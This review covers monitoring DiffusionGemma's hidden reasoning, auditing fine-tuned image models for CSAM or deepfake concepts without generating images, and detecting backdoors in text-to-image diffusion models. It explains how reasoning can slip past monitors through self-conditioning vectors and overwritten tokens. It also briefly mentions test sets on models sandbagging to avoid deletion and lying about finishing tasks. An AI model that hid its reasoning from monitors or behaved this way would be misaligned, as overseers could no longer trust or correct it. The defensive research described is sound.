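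An ordinary language model writes one token at a time and cannot change it afterwards. On hard problems it usually writes out its reasoning before the answer, and developers can have a second AI model, called a monitor, check this text for signs of misbehaviour. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, explain why a model cannot easily avoid writing out its reasoning. While the model computes a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layer can return to the first layer only as a written token, so a long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text.

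DiffusionGemma, which Google released in June 2026, instead starts with 256 random tokens and refines them all in parallel, which makes it up to four times faster on graphics processors, according to Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide*. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every position, using the tokens on both sides. The sampler then draws a token for each position, keeps those with the highest confidence and replaces the rest with new random tokens.

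The sampler measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when a single token has all the probability. It ranks the positions from most to least certain and keeps as many as it can, provided the entropies of all but the last one kept add up to no more than 0.1. If four positions have entropies of 0.02, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.9, it keeps the first three, because 0.02 + 0.05 is 0.07. Keeping the fourth would add 0.3 to the sum and bring it to 0.37, which is over the limit. The sampler chooses again at each step, so it can later replace a word it kept earlier. Once the canvas is finished, typically after 12 to 16 steps and at most 48, the model fixes the text and starts the next canvas.

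Each step also passes on a second set of vectors, called self-conditioning vectors. The vector for position $i$ is an average of the vectors $w_v$ for all the tokens $v$ in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities:

$$s_i=\sum_v p_{i,v}\,w_v$$

If the model gives "9" a probability of 0.6 and "8" a probability of 0.4, the vector is $0.6\,w_9+0.4\,w_8$. The canvas can show only one of the two digits, but the next step receives information about both.

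The model can therefore reason in two ways that don't show in the finished text. It can carry alternatives in these vectors, or it can write a word, use it and then overwrite it. Text diffusion models often overwrite what they have written. Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues (2026) found in *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models* that when three such models produced harmful text at an intermediate step, the final output was harmless in 63% to 73% of cases.

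### The DiffusionGemma audit

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, Google DeepMind, June 2026) audits how much of DiffusionGemma's reasoning people can follow. It compares DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary language model Google based it on.

They first measured opaque serial depth, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues had defined as the length of the longest chain of simple operations between one readable state and the next, where each operation depends on the result of the one before. For example, adding four numbers takes three additions but has a depth of two, because the first two additions can happen at the same time.

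| Model | Upper limit on opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between steps are unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, if those states are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |

The figure of 28.6 assumes that the model uses all 48 steps. Engels and colleagues estimate that the usual depth would be about a third as large. Even then, the answer depends mainly on whether the states between steps count as readable.

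The researchers removed most of the information from DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors by keeping only the tokens with a probability of at least 3% and spreading the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science, so its average performance did not depend on the removed information. The researchers leave open whether its performance on particular problems does.

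They then used 800 prompts from real users to check whether the remaining tokens were understandable. They counted a token as understandable if it matched, or was similar in meaning to, a token within ten places of its position in the final text. More than 85% of the tokens met this standard even in the first steps. The standard is loose, since a common word such as "the" will often appear within ten places by chance. The tokens that don't meet it might also be the most important ones for an audit, because reasoning that the model later removes may not resemble the final text.

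The label "readable" is open to dispute. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) proposes a stricter definition, under which a state is not readable if the model adds the vectors of several tokens and feeds back the sum, because such a sum has no clear equivalent in natural language. DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors are weighted sums of this kind, so they would probably not qualify, even with only a few tokens in each.

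### Whether a monitor can follow DiffusionGemma

Engels and colleagues also tested directly how much a monitor could infer from DiffusionGemma's written reasoning and answers. In some tests, they added a hint or an opinion to a question, and the monitor had to determine whether the addition had changed the model's answer. In others, the problem required a known theorem, and the monitor had to find evidence that the model had used it. The monitor did about equally well with DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4.

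This result covers only six of the twelve datasets in the collection. The researchers excluded five because at least one of the models did not react enough to the change in the question. One of those five tested whether a model would deliberately give wrong answers to avoid deletion. They excluded a sixth, meant to catch a model lying about having completed a task, because DiffusionGemma never told that lie. The audit therefore provides little evidence about whether a monitor could catch serious deception.

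The responses were also long enough to fill many canvases. DiffusionGemma can't change a canvas once it's finished, so from one canvas to the next it works much like an ordinary language model. Engels and colleagues warn that reasoning within a single canvas may be harder to monitor, and that future models may have larger canvases. They also don't know whether their results depend on how Google trained DiffusionGemma.

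Their case studies show that a model can overwrite an intermediate step within a single canvas. They asked the model to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In one run, it first wrote the 3, used it to calculate the following numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor that read only the final text would miss the digit used to calculate the later numbers. The model did not always manage this, and sometimes "Gold" never became its first choice.

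Another case was less worrying. DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer before the reasoning. It first put 9, then corrected this to 8 as it filled in the reasoning over the next three steps. The intermediate predictions show this correction, but someone reading only the finished text might think that the answer had come first.

A monitor could also read the predictions from each step, but with 12 to 16 steps per canvas it would have many times as much text to process. Even a complete record would leave some of the order unknown. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, found that DiffusionGemma settles about 13 to 26 tokens at a time, so the order within each group is largely unknown. Engels, McDougall and colleagues, in *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, consider its process for reaching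 an answer harder to follow than an ordinary model's, even though most of its intermediate states are readable.

If future models reason in less readable forms, auditors may have to rely more on activations. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared ways to detect whether a hint had changed a model's answer. They used small language models, some of which wrote out their reasoning while others kept it in hidden vectors. A probe on the activations at the answer was the most consistently accurate method, whether or not the reasoning was readable. They did not test text diffusion models, and they trained the probe on examples in which they already knew whether the hint had changed the answer.

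## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model

Most image models that people share online are fine-tuned versions of a few public base models, often shared as small LoRA files. An auditor who also has the base model can limit the audit to what fine-tuning changed. Platforms that host shared models, such as Civitai and Hugging Face, have the most use for this comparison. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) report in *Deepfakes on Demand* that someone can make a deepfake LoRA of a person with as few as 20 images and 15 minutes of computing, and that platforms host such LoRAs even though their terms of service forbid them.

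### Unreliable labels and content that nobody may generate

Platforms know little about the files they host. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) collected the descriptions and metadata of 63,288 image LoRAs from one large platform. About 21% contained a detailed training record. Another 45% gave only the base model, the length of training and a single trigger word, the word a user types to call up what the LoRA has learned. Trigger words are often invented strings such as "sks", and most of the LoRAs in a separate collection of about 100,000 from Civitai listed none. A tester who doesn't know the trigger word may generate many images without seeing what the LoRA was made to produce.

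*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers cannot lawfully try to generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the United States and several other jurisdictions, where the attempt is illegal regardless of intent or success. The main US clearinghouse for reports of child exploitation received 67,000 reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), which also deals with non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), adds that a test that generates no images would spare investigators from viewing the material.

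### PAIA compares prediction errors

Prompt-Agnostic Image-Free Auditing (PAIA), a method from 2025, tests whether a fine-tuned model has learned a particular concept, such as a celebrity or a cartoon character. It relies on the fact that a model which has learned to draw someone also gets better at removing noise from pictures of that person. The auditor generates no images, but does need about ten existing images of the suspected concept. The test has four steps:

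1. Add a known amount of noise to each image and write a prompt for it with a captioning model.
2. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the noisy image and measure how far each one's noise prediction is from the true noise.
3. Do the same with images of unrelated concepts, to learn what differences to expect when the fine-tuned model has not learned the concept.
4. Check whether the differences for the suspected concept are unusual by comparison.

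PAIA's developers call the difference between the two models the calibrated error. For one image at timestep $t$, with prompt $c$, it is

$$C_t=\lVert e_{\theta'}(x_t,t,c)-e\rVert^2-\lVert e_{\theta_0}(x_t,t,c)-e\rVert^2$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the base model's weights and $\theta'$ for the fine-tuned ones. They divide this by the base model's error so that they can compare different timesteps. If the base model's error on a picture of the celebrity is 0.20 and the fine-tuned model's is 0.15, the result is −25%. For an unrelated picture, the fine-tuned model might do slightly worse, at 0.21, which gives +5%.

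The early, noisy steps separate learned concepts from unrelated ones best, because the model settles the main content there. But the prompt also has most influence at those steps, and the auditor doesn't know the prompts used in training. PAIA therefore uses a conditional calibrated error, which replaces $\theta'$ in the formula with

$$\theta^*=\begin{cases}\theta' & \text{if } t\le T/2\\ \theta'' & \text{if } t>T/2\end{cases}$$

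Here $T$ is the noisiest timestep, and $\theta''$ is the fine-tuned model with its cross-attention layers, which process the prompt, reset to the base model's weights. The test uses $\theta''$ in the noisy half and the whole fine-tuned model in the late half.

In the last step, PAIA uses an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random points and marks a case as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest. About 120 unrelated images were enough to train it. The auditor has to retrain it for each model because the errors depend on the fine-tuned weights.

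### The prompt's influence fades late in denoising

The argument for trusting the late steps comes from the softmax function in cross-attention. If a token has attention weight $p$, that weight changes with the token's score at a rate of $p(1-p)$. The rate is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5, but only about 0.02 at a weight of 0.98. Once a position in the image gives nearly all its attention to a single token, small changes to the prompt hardly affect where it attends.

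In PAIA's measurements of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the weight on the marker that begins every prompt approached 1 as denoising went on, and the sensitivity approached zero. The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 computes each token's vector only from that token and the ones before it, so the opening marker has the same vector in every prompt. A position that attends only to the marker therefore receives no information about the rest of the prompt. If the encoder also used later tokens, the marker's vector could carry that information, and these measurements alone would not prove that the prompt stops mattering. Models that let text and image tokens attend to one another, such as Stable Diffusion 3, may behave differently.

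A more direct test changed the prompts. PAIA was almost as accurate with machine-written captions as with the original training prompts, and only slightly less accurate with random words or no prompt.

### How well PAIA works

The developers tested PAIA on 320 models they had fine-tuned themselves. They compared it with output tests that searched for a prompt, generated images and ran a classifier on them. The rates below are for models trained on celebrities, with equal numbers of learned and unlearned concepts. The false positive rates follow from the published precision and recall.

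| Method | True positive rate | False positive rate | Seconds per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIA | 94% | 10% | 54 (483 for the first concept) |
| Optimised prompts (PEZ) and classifier | 76% | 25% | 1,162 |
| Adversarial prompts (UnlearnDiff) and classifier | 92% | 75% | 2,010 |
| Captions as prompts and classifier | 6% | 0% | 75 |

PAIA was the most accurate method, at 92%. Its developers report that it is 18 to 40 times faster than the methods that search for prompts when the auditor tests one model for several concepts and can reuse the errors on unrelated images. For the first concept tested in a model, PAIA is only about two to four times faster.

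Output tests did better when the trigger was a word unrelated to the concept. With such triggers, simply using captions as prompts reached 85% accuracy on cartoon characters, compared with 92% for PAIA. The developers think models learn concepts with unusual triggers more strongly, which would make those concepts easier to find by any method.

PAIA also exceeded 90% accuracy on 771 models shared on Civitai. In a breakdown of 690 community models, accuracy was 92.7% for films, 94.0% for celebrities, 95.8% for video games and 96.9% for cartoons. Many errors involved closely related concepts, such as two characters from the same film.

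These tests again used equal numbers of real and innocent cases, which a platform would never have. For the celebrity models from Civitai, the published figures imply a true positive rate of 93% and a false positive rate of about 5%. At those rates, if 10 models out of 10,000 depict a particular actor, PAIA would find about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 500 others. PAIA could still work well as a first filter, because a platform can check the flagged models by generating pictures of the actor, which is usually lawful.

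PAIA measures prediction error rather than hidden activations, so it can't show where in the network a concept is stored. It also measures improvement over the base model. If the base model can already draw a famous actor well, training on that actor may barely lower the error, and PAIA could miss the fine-tuning. All the models in these tests were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which accounts for only 4% of the LoRAs that Africa and colleagues surveyed, compared with 69% for FLUX.

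### Gaussian probing reads activations from pure noise

Auditors cannot use PAIA for CSAM, because they would need illegal images to run it. Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, developed Gaussian probing to avoid this requirement. Its probes are samples of random noise, not linear probes.

The auditor adds the LoRA to its base model and starts denoising from pure noise, without a prompt. During each of 30 steps, the auditor records the activations at a few chosen layers, then averages them over the steps and over many noise samples:

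$$\Phi=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{30}\sum_{t=1}^{30}h_t(n_j)$$

Here $n_j$ is one of $m$ noise samples, and $h_t(n_j)$ is the activation it produces at step $t$. A linear classifier, trained on LoRAs with known labels, then classifies each average as ordinary content, adult sexual content or CSAM. The method doesn't need to subtract the base model's activations. Every LoRA runs on the same base, which contributes about the same amount each time, so the classifier can learn to ignore it.

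The researchers don't decode the latent into a picture, and Suriyakumar told MIT that they never run the model all the way to the end. Stopping early could matter legally, because a latent that has gone through every denoising step is already a compressed picture, even if nobody looks at it. An organisation that adopts the method would need legal advice on which step to stop at.

The researchers did not hold or train any CSAM LoRAs. They tested the method on such files through organisations with legal authority to hold them. For the other two classes, they used about 1,000 LoRAs from Civitai.

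| Base model | CSAM LoRAs | Noise samples per LoRA | CSAM LoRAs detected | Ordinary LoRAs wrongly flagged as CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 512 | All | Under 1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 34 | 512 | All | Under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 4 | All | 4.21% |

The classifier also flagged about 2% to 4% of the adult LoRAs as CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that some of these may have been trained on illegal images, but they could not check this.

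Detection was perfect, but the samples were small, so the true detection rate could be lower. At 95% confidence, it could be as low as 85% for the sample with 18 out of 18 detected, and 96% for the one with 74 out of 74. False alarms are the larger problem for a platform. At a false alarm rate of 4.21%, screening 100,000 ordinary FLUX LoRAs would wrongly flag about 4,200, and the platform could not lawfully check any of them by generating images.

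Gaussian probing also takes a lot of computation. With 512 noise samples and 30 steps, it runs the denoising network 15,360 times per LoRA, enough to generate about 250 images with guidance. For adult content, which platforms can lawfully generate, a natural comparison would be a test of the model's outputs that uses the same amount of computation, but Suriyakumar and colleagues compared their method only with classifiers that take the LoRA's weights as input. The FLUX results, which used only four samples, suggest that far fewer than 512 may be enough, although the small number may also have contributed to the higher false positive rate.

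### Whether the classifier detects content or training habits

A classifier could separate the three classes without detecting anything about their content. For example, among the Stable Diffusion XL LoRAs from Civitai, those for adult content had a median rank of 64, compared with 32 for the others. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that a classifier given only the size of each layer's update did about as well as one given a compressed version of the weights.

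An uploader could try to defeat such a classifier by rescaling the updates. Giving every layer's update the same size lowered the AUROC of the classifier on compressed weights from 0.920 to 0.832, but slightly raised that of Gaussian probing, from 0.924 to 0.943. Rescaling also changes how strongly each layer's update acts, so the uploader would have to check that the LoRA still worked.

The researchers also trained about 2,000 LoRAs with randomly chosen settings, half on ordinary images and half on adult ones. They then tested whether a classifier could distinguish LoRAs trained on two different collections of ordinary images. A classifier given the weights could do this for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, which means that it had learned to recognise particular datasets. A classifier using Gaussian probing did little better than chance on those two models, but it still separated ordinary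 from adult content. On Stable Diffusion XL, Gaussian probing seemed to pick up both the dataset and the content.

This kind of shortcut is harder to rule out in the CSAM results. Suriyakumar and colleagues withheld details of where the CSAM LoRAs came from, to avoid helping anyone find them. If the people who made those LoRAs shared training habits that are rare on Civitai, those habits could explain part of the separation.

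The choice of layers matters too. Some LoRAs change only the text encoder, and tests using activations from the middle of the U-Net missed them entirely. In tests on adult content with Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding activations from the text encoder raised the true positive rate by 28 percentage points.

### Reading the LoRA file without running a model

Africa and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, read the weights in a way that ignores the size of the update. They treat what a LoRA adds to a layer as roughly

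$$BA\,x\approx g\,(a\cdot x)\,w$$

where $a$ is the cue in the input $x$ that activates the LoRA, $w$ is the direction it then adds to the layer's output, and $g$ is its strength. Standard linear algebra (the singular value decomposition) recovers $w$ from $BA$. Rescaling changes $g$ and a new trigger word mainly changes $a$, but neither should change $w$ much if the LoRA is to produce the same subject. The researchers join the directions from 16 cross-attention matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.5 into one list of 12,480 numbers and train a simple classifier on it, which needs no graphics processor.

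As a lawful substitute for harmful LoRAs, they trained LoRAs on synthetic faces of children, young people and adults, and tested whether the classifier could recognise the age group. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.967 for their own version of Gaussian probing. On a wider benchmark of seven subjects, including birds, textures and faces, Gaussian probing did slightly better, with 0.986 compared with 0.976. Combining the two methods gave an AUROC of up to 0.995.

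Despite these high AUROCs, the classifiers made a fair number of errors. When each had to name one of the seven subjects, its average accuracy across subjects was 74% using the weights, 82% using Gaussian probing and 90% using both. The classifiers also relied partly on the source of the pictures. One trained to recognise bird LoRAs from two datasets had an AUROC of 0.957, but when it was trained on only one dataset, its AUROC on the other was 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which one was used for training.

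The age classifier did not confidently misclassify any of 627 LoRAs trained on unrelated subjects. It also still worked under random noise and lower numerical precision, though Africa and colleagues found two moderately effective ways to evade it and withheld the details. The main uncertainty is whether age is a good enough substitute. A LoRA trained on a family's holiday photos could look like a child LoRA without being harmful, and the researchers did not test any LoRA that combined children with sexual content. CISPA, a German information security research centre, reports that one of its researchers has similarly called for better lawful substitutes.

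### What the auditor must know beforehand

| | PAIA | Gaussian probing | Weight directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for each suspected concept | About ten images of it | A set of LoRAs labelled by content | A set of LoRAs labelled by content, or a lawful substitute |
| Needed for each file | The fine-tuned model and its base | The LoRA and its base | The LoRA and the name of its base |
| What the auditor reads | Errors in the predicted noise | Hidden activations | Weights |
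| What a positive result suggests | The model has learned this concept | The LoRA resembles those in a known class | The LoRA resembles those in a known class |

PAIA suits narrow questions that come up one at a time, such as whether a LoRA depicts a particular actor. The auditor can test for a new person as soon as ten photographs of them are available. The other two methods need many fine-tuned models for each class, but can then screen every new upload for the same few kinds of content. Gaussian probing still requires some illegal material, since someone with legal authority has to hold the CSAM LoRAs used to train the classifier.

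*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* suggests that it may be more useful to find out whether a model was trained on images of a particular person than whether it was trained on a particular illegal image. PAIA might still help with this, because an auditor could run it with ordinary photographs of that person. A positive result would show that the model has learned the person's likeness, but not that it was trained on sexual images.

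None of the three methods is suited to finding unexpected changes. PAIA tests only for the concept in the auditor's images, and the classifiers can assign only the classes they were trained on. Tampering that leaves images looking normal would change the weights and activations, but it would not belong to any of these classes.

### A difference shows change, not intent

Every LoRA changes its base model. Some, such as those that let the model generate an image in fewer steps, change the activations a great deal without adding any subject. A large difference is not suspicious in itself, so the auditor has to show what kind of change it is.

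Even a correct classification is weak evidence of why someone made the LoRA. Suriyakumar and colleagues define their target by how the model was trained, as direct fine-tuning on a category of data. An artist might train a LoRA on nude life drawings to improve anatomy, and a classifier could put it in the same class as one made for pornography. A maker can also be unaware that fine-tuning has made a model less safe. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned a model on pictures that their classifiers rated safe, it produced unsafe images more often.

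A comparison can also miss risks that come from the base model. Many base models can already generate adult content, so a LoRA that leaves this ability unchanged would look harmless, even though people using it could still generate such content. A platform that wants to know what the combined model can do needs to test the base model as well.

MIT's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* describes how a hosting platform could use Gaussian probing to quickly remove a flagged model or block its upload. Given the false alarm rates, a flag is better used to choose which files to hold for review. With suspected CSAM, the reviewer would have to rely on other evidence, such as the training record and the uploader's other files, or refer the case to an organisation legally allowed to examine it. Suriyakumar and colleagues also warn that automatic filtering without clear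 policies and human oversight could become censorship.

### When the base model is unknown

An auditor can usually identify the family of a LoRA file's base model easily. Africa and colleagues could identify it from the description for 98% of the files in their survey, and the auditor can check it against the dimensions of the LoRA's matrices. Finding the exact version is harder. For example, Pony and Illustrious are popular fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion XL, and a LoRA made for either would normally fit the original too. If the auditor uses the wrong version, the LoRA may behave differently than it does for its users.

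The problem is worse when someone has merged the fine-tuning into the full weights and does not name the base model. PAIA then has no base model to use for comparison. An auditor who picks the wrong one would also measure differences unrelated to the fine-tuning.

One possible solution is to build a substitute base model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, do this for language models. They take a public model, possibly from a different family, and train it on about 10,000 harmless prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations. They then run both models on new prompts and add up the remaining differences across layers:

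$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\lVert h_l^{\text{substitute}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\rVert$$

The substitute learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour, so the score should be highest on prompts related to that behaviour.

The researchers tested this on models with known hidden behaviours, using 518 groups of ten prompts. They scored the ten highest-ranked groups on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups came first. The ranking for a model that reacted to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter scored 0.74 with the better of two distance measures, compared with about 0.01 for a random order. Rankings for three other models they had trained scored between 0.32 and 0.62. The researchers specified a few of the groups to be close to the triggers, which made the test somewhat easier. They argued that any large collection of prompts would contain such topics.

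An equivalent for image models would have to match activations across many noise levels as well as many prompts. The method also gives the auditor a list of unusual prompts to investigate, whereas PAIA and Gaussian probing each test for a concept or class chosen in advance.

### When several LoRAs are combined

Users often load several LoRAs at once, such as one for a character and one for a watercolour style. The combined model may produce something that none of the files could produce alone, so a platform that screens each upload separately could approve all of them. Suriyakumar and colleagues exclude such combinations and merged models from their study.

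Someone can also merge several LoRAs into one file. If two LoRAs have ranks 16 and 32, the merged update has rank at most 48, and an auditor generally can't separate it into the original two. Africa and colleagues show mathematically why merging is a problem for a detector that reads only the strongest direction in each layer. Suppose a character LoRA has strength 1, a watercolour LoRA has strength 3, and they act in unrelated directions. In an equal merge, the strongest direction is the watercolour style, so the detector gets no information about the character.

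Reading several directions per layer reduces this risk and has little downside. Using the three strongest directions gave an AUROC of 0.985 on unmerged LoRAs, compared with 0.979 using one. But this helps only if the character's direction is still among the three strongest, and merging many LoRAs could push it below them.

PAIA may work better on mixtures, because the auditor tests for one concept at a time. Its accuracy stayed about the same on single LoRAs trained on two or three concepts, apart from a slight drop for models with two celebrities. Its developers did not test separately trained LoRAs loaded together, which could interfere with one another in ways that a single training run would have corrected.

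## Detecting backdoors from attention and noise predictions

Ordinary prompts are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the model works normally until the trigger appears. The trigger makes the model generate something other than what the prompt describes, and it may also change the model's attention, activations and noise predictions in ways that a detector can measure.

### What a backdoor changes inside the model

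Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, describe planting a backdoor as training a model to generate the attacker's target when the trigger is present and otherwise to behave as much like the original model as possible. The target can be one fixed image, a small patch in an otherwise normal picture, a different style, or one object in place of another. A fixed image overrides the whole prompt, while a swapped object leaves most of the prompt's influence intact.

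A trigger in the prompt affects the text vectors first, then cross-attention, then the predicted noise and finally the latent. Attackers can change the model anywhere along this path. If they change the text encoder, the denoising network can keep its original weights and receive misleading vectors. If they change the cross-attention weights, the text vectors stay normal, but the image positions receive the wrong information from them. An auditor who compared only the text encoder with the public original would miss a change to the cross-attention weights.

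Most detector tests use some of the following five attacks. The classification comes from *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

| Attack | Part of the model changed | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Text encoder | A single character |
| VillanDiffusion | A LoRA | A word |
| BadT2I | All parameters | A phrase |
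| EvilEdit | U-Net (cross-attention weights) | A phrase |
| IBA | Text encoder | A sentence structure |

Rickrolling and IBA both change the text encoder, yet most detectors find Rickrolling easily but perform poorly on IBA. The location of a backdoor is therefore a poor predictor of how hard it is to detect.

### Flagging a prompt and judging a model

Input-level detection checks, while the model runs, whether a particular prompt is activating a backdoor. Model-level detection checks a model for a backdoor when nobody knows the trigger. Usage varies, and Lin and colleagues use "model-level" for methods that remove a backdoor.

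A company that runs an image service can apply an input-level detector to every request, but an auditor checking a newly uploaded model has no user requests to test and must supply the prompts. If none of the auditor's 10,000 prompts contains the trigger, even a perfect input-level detector will find nothing.

Detectors that use attention, activations or noise predictions mostly do input-level detection. Researchers usually test them on models known to have a backdoor, with about equal numbers of ordinary and triggered prompts. A high score shows that the detector can distinguish triggered prompts from ordinary ones, but not that it can distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

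### Attention maps that become alike

T2IShield, published in 2024, was an early detector based on cross-attention. A trigger can make the attention maps for all the words, which normally differ, take on a similar structure. One version of T2IShield, FTT, summarises this similarity as a single number and compares it with a fixed threshold. Another, CDA, compares how the maps vary together and uses a trained classifier.

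The signal depends on what the backdoor does to the image. Lin and colleagues saw it clearly in a VillanDiffusion model that replaced the whole image, but not in an EvilEdit model that replaced one object. In the EvilEdit model, the other words in the prompt still had their normal effects, and their attention maps remained distinct.

A fixed threshold can miss triggered prompts even when the signal exists. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested FTT on IBA, its AUROC was 0.94, so it ranked most triggered prompts as more suspicious than ordinary ones. But its F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, was only 0.7%, because the threshold was wrong for this attack and FTT caught almost no triggered prompts.

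### How attention changes from step to step

The four researchers who developed T2IShield also designed IBA and then a new detector, Dynamic Attention Analysis (DAA). DAA tracks attention to the marker that ends every prompt. In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, this marker can summarise all the words before it. During ordinary generation, attention quickly shifts from the end marker to the important words. The researchers found that it shifts more slowly when the prompt contains a trigger.

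The simpler version of DAA measures how much each token's attention map $M_i$ changes between one denoising step and the next:

$$\Delta_i^j=\lVert M_i^{j+1}-M_i^j\rVert$$

It then subtracts the average change for the other tokens from the change for the end marker, $L$, and adds up the differences over a few early steps:

$$\text{score}=\sum_j\left(\Delta_L^j-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i<L}\Delta_i^j\right)$$

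If the end marker's map changes by 0.03 in one step and the other maps change by 0.02 on average, that step contributes 0.01 to the total. If the end marker's map changes by only 0.015, the step contributes −0.005. A low total is suspicious. The second version, DAA-S, also models how the maps of different tokens influence one another.

The researchers tested DAA on five attacks. For each attack, they built six backdoors with different triggers, using four for training and two for testing. The dataset contained 6,500 triggered prompts and the same prompts with the trigger removed. This is a good control because the detector cannot succeed just by recognising the subject of the prompt. However, they excluded prompts on which the attack had failed, so the results apply only to triggers that worked.

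DAA-S had an average AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.800 for the best earlier detector. It was nearly perfect on Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion and reached 0.975 on IBA, but only 0.802 on EvilEdit and 0.613 on BadT2I. Using the start marker or the average of all tokens instead of the end marker lowered the average AUROC to between 0.64 and 0.68.

DAA is also faster than T2IShield, taking about 0.4 seconds per prompt compared with 3.2. It needs only the first five or six steps, so a service could stop a suspicious request before finishing the image.

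### How the model responds to stronger or weaker attention

The detectors above observe the model as it runs. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, disturb it and measure the reaction. Their detector, SET, multiplies the attention scores $S$ by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax:

$$R^\lambda=\text{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V$$

In the earlier example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "red", "fox" and "snow" gave weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the weights become more even, at 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. With $\lambda = 7$, "red" gets more than 99.9% of the weight. SET measures the average squared difference between the layer's output with and without this change. It does this for five values of $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 20, in several layers and over the first five steps.

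A small network then learns what the reactions to 1,000 ordinary prompts have in common. It maps them close to a central point and draws a boundary around most of them. SET flags any prompt whose reaction falls outside it. This design requires the model's weights but no examples of triggers.

Li, Li and colleagues prove that when $\lambda$ is very close to 1, the average reaction grows with $(\lambda-1)^2$, at a rate that can differ between ordinary and triggered prompts. The proof assumes that the two rates differ and does not predict which is higher. It also doesn't cover values of $\lambda$ as far from 1 as 0.2 or 20, so the case for SET depends on its experiments.

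On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SET had an average AUROC of 0.951 and an accuracy of 84.8% over the five attacks, compared with 0.860 and 78.3% for DAA-S. For IBA, SET ranked prompts much better than the other detectors, with an AUROC of 0.929, but its accuracy was only 64.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The boundary it learned from ordinary prompts was evidently poorly placed for this attack.

SET is also very sensitive to its settings. Training on 800 ordinary prompts instead of 1,000 lowered the average AUROC from 0.951 to 0.618, and training on 1,200 lowered it to 0.445. Reading only the seventh step instead of the first five gave 0.683. Researchers with triggered prompts can find settings that work, but an auditor facing an unknown backdoor cannot check whether those settings still work.

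### Unusual neuron activations

In image classifiers, a backdoor sometimes depends on a few neurons that are very active when the trigger is present and nearly inactive otherwise. Lin and colleagues looked for such neurons in diffusion models by running clean and triggered inputs and measuring the difference in each neuron's activation magnitude.

In a model that generates images without prompts, a few neurons reacted much more strongly to the trigger at the start of generation, but the difference faded. In a version of Stable Diffusion backdoored through personalised fine-tuning, the neurons behaved more alike, and differences appeared only as generation continued. These comparisons help researchers understand a known backdoor, but they require the trigger and do not give a detection rate.

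NaviT2I, a detector from 2025, uses activations and doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. It hides each word of the prompt in turn and measures how much the activations change in the first denoising step. If one word has a far larger effect than its meaning would explain, the detector flags the prompt.

Reading only the first step is quick, but it misses backdoors that act later. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that NaviT2I classified only 52.7% of prompts correctly for personalised backdoors. They observed that these backdoors had small effects on the noise predictions at first and larger ones in the middle and later steps. This agrees with the late changes in activations that Lin and colleagues saw.

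### Noise predictions that change abruptly

Wang, Gu and colleagues developed TNC-Defense, which compares the noise predictions from adjacent steps. Their idea is that a triggered model has to leave its normal course to reach the attacker's target, and that its predictions change abruptly when it does. For prompt $c$, the score at each step is the mean squared difference:

$$\text{TNC}_t(c)=\text{mean}\left[\big(e_t(c)-e_{t-1}(c)\big)^2\right]$$

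Suppose the predicted noise has only four values, and at one step they are (0.5, −1.0, 0.2, 0.8). With an ordinary prompt, the next prediction might be (0.4, −0.9, 0.3, 0.8). The squared differences are 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0, so the score is 0.0075. With a triggered prompt, the next prediction might be (0.1, −0.6, 0.5, 0.8). The squared differences are then 0.16, 0.16, 0.09 and 0, and the score is 0.1025.

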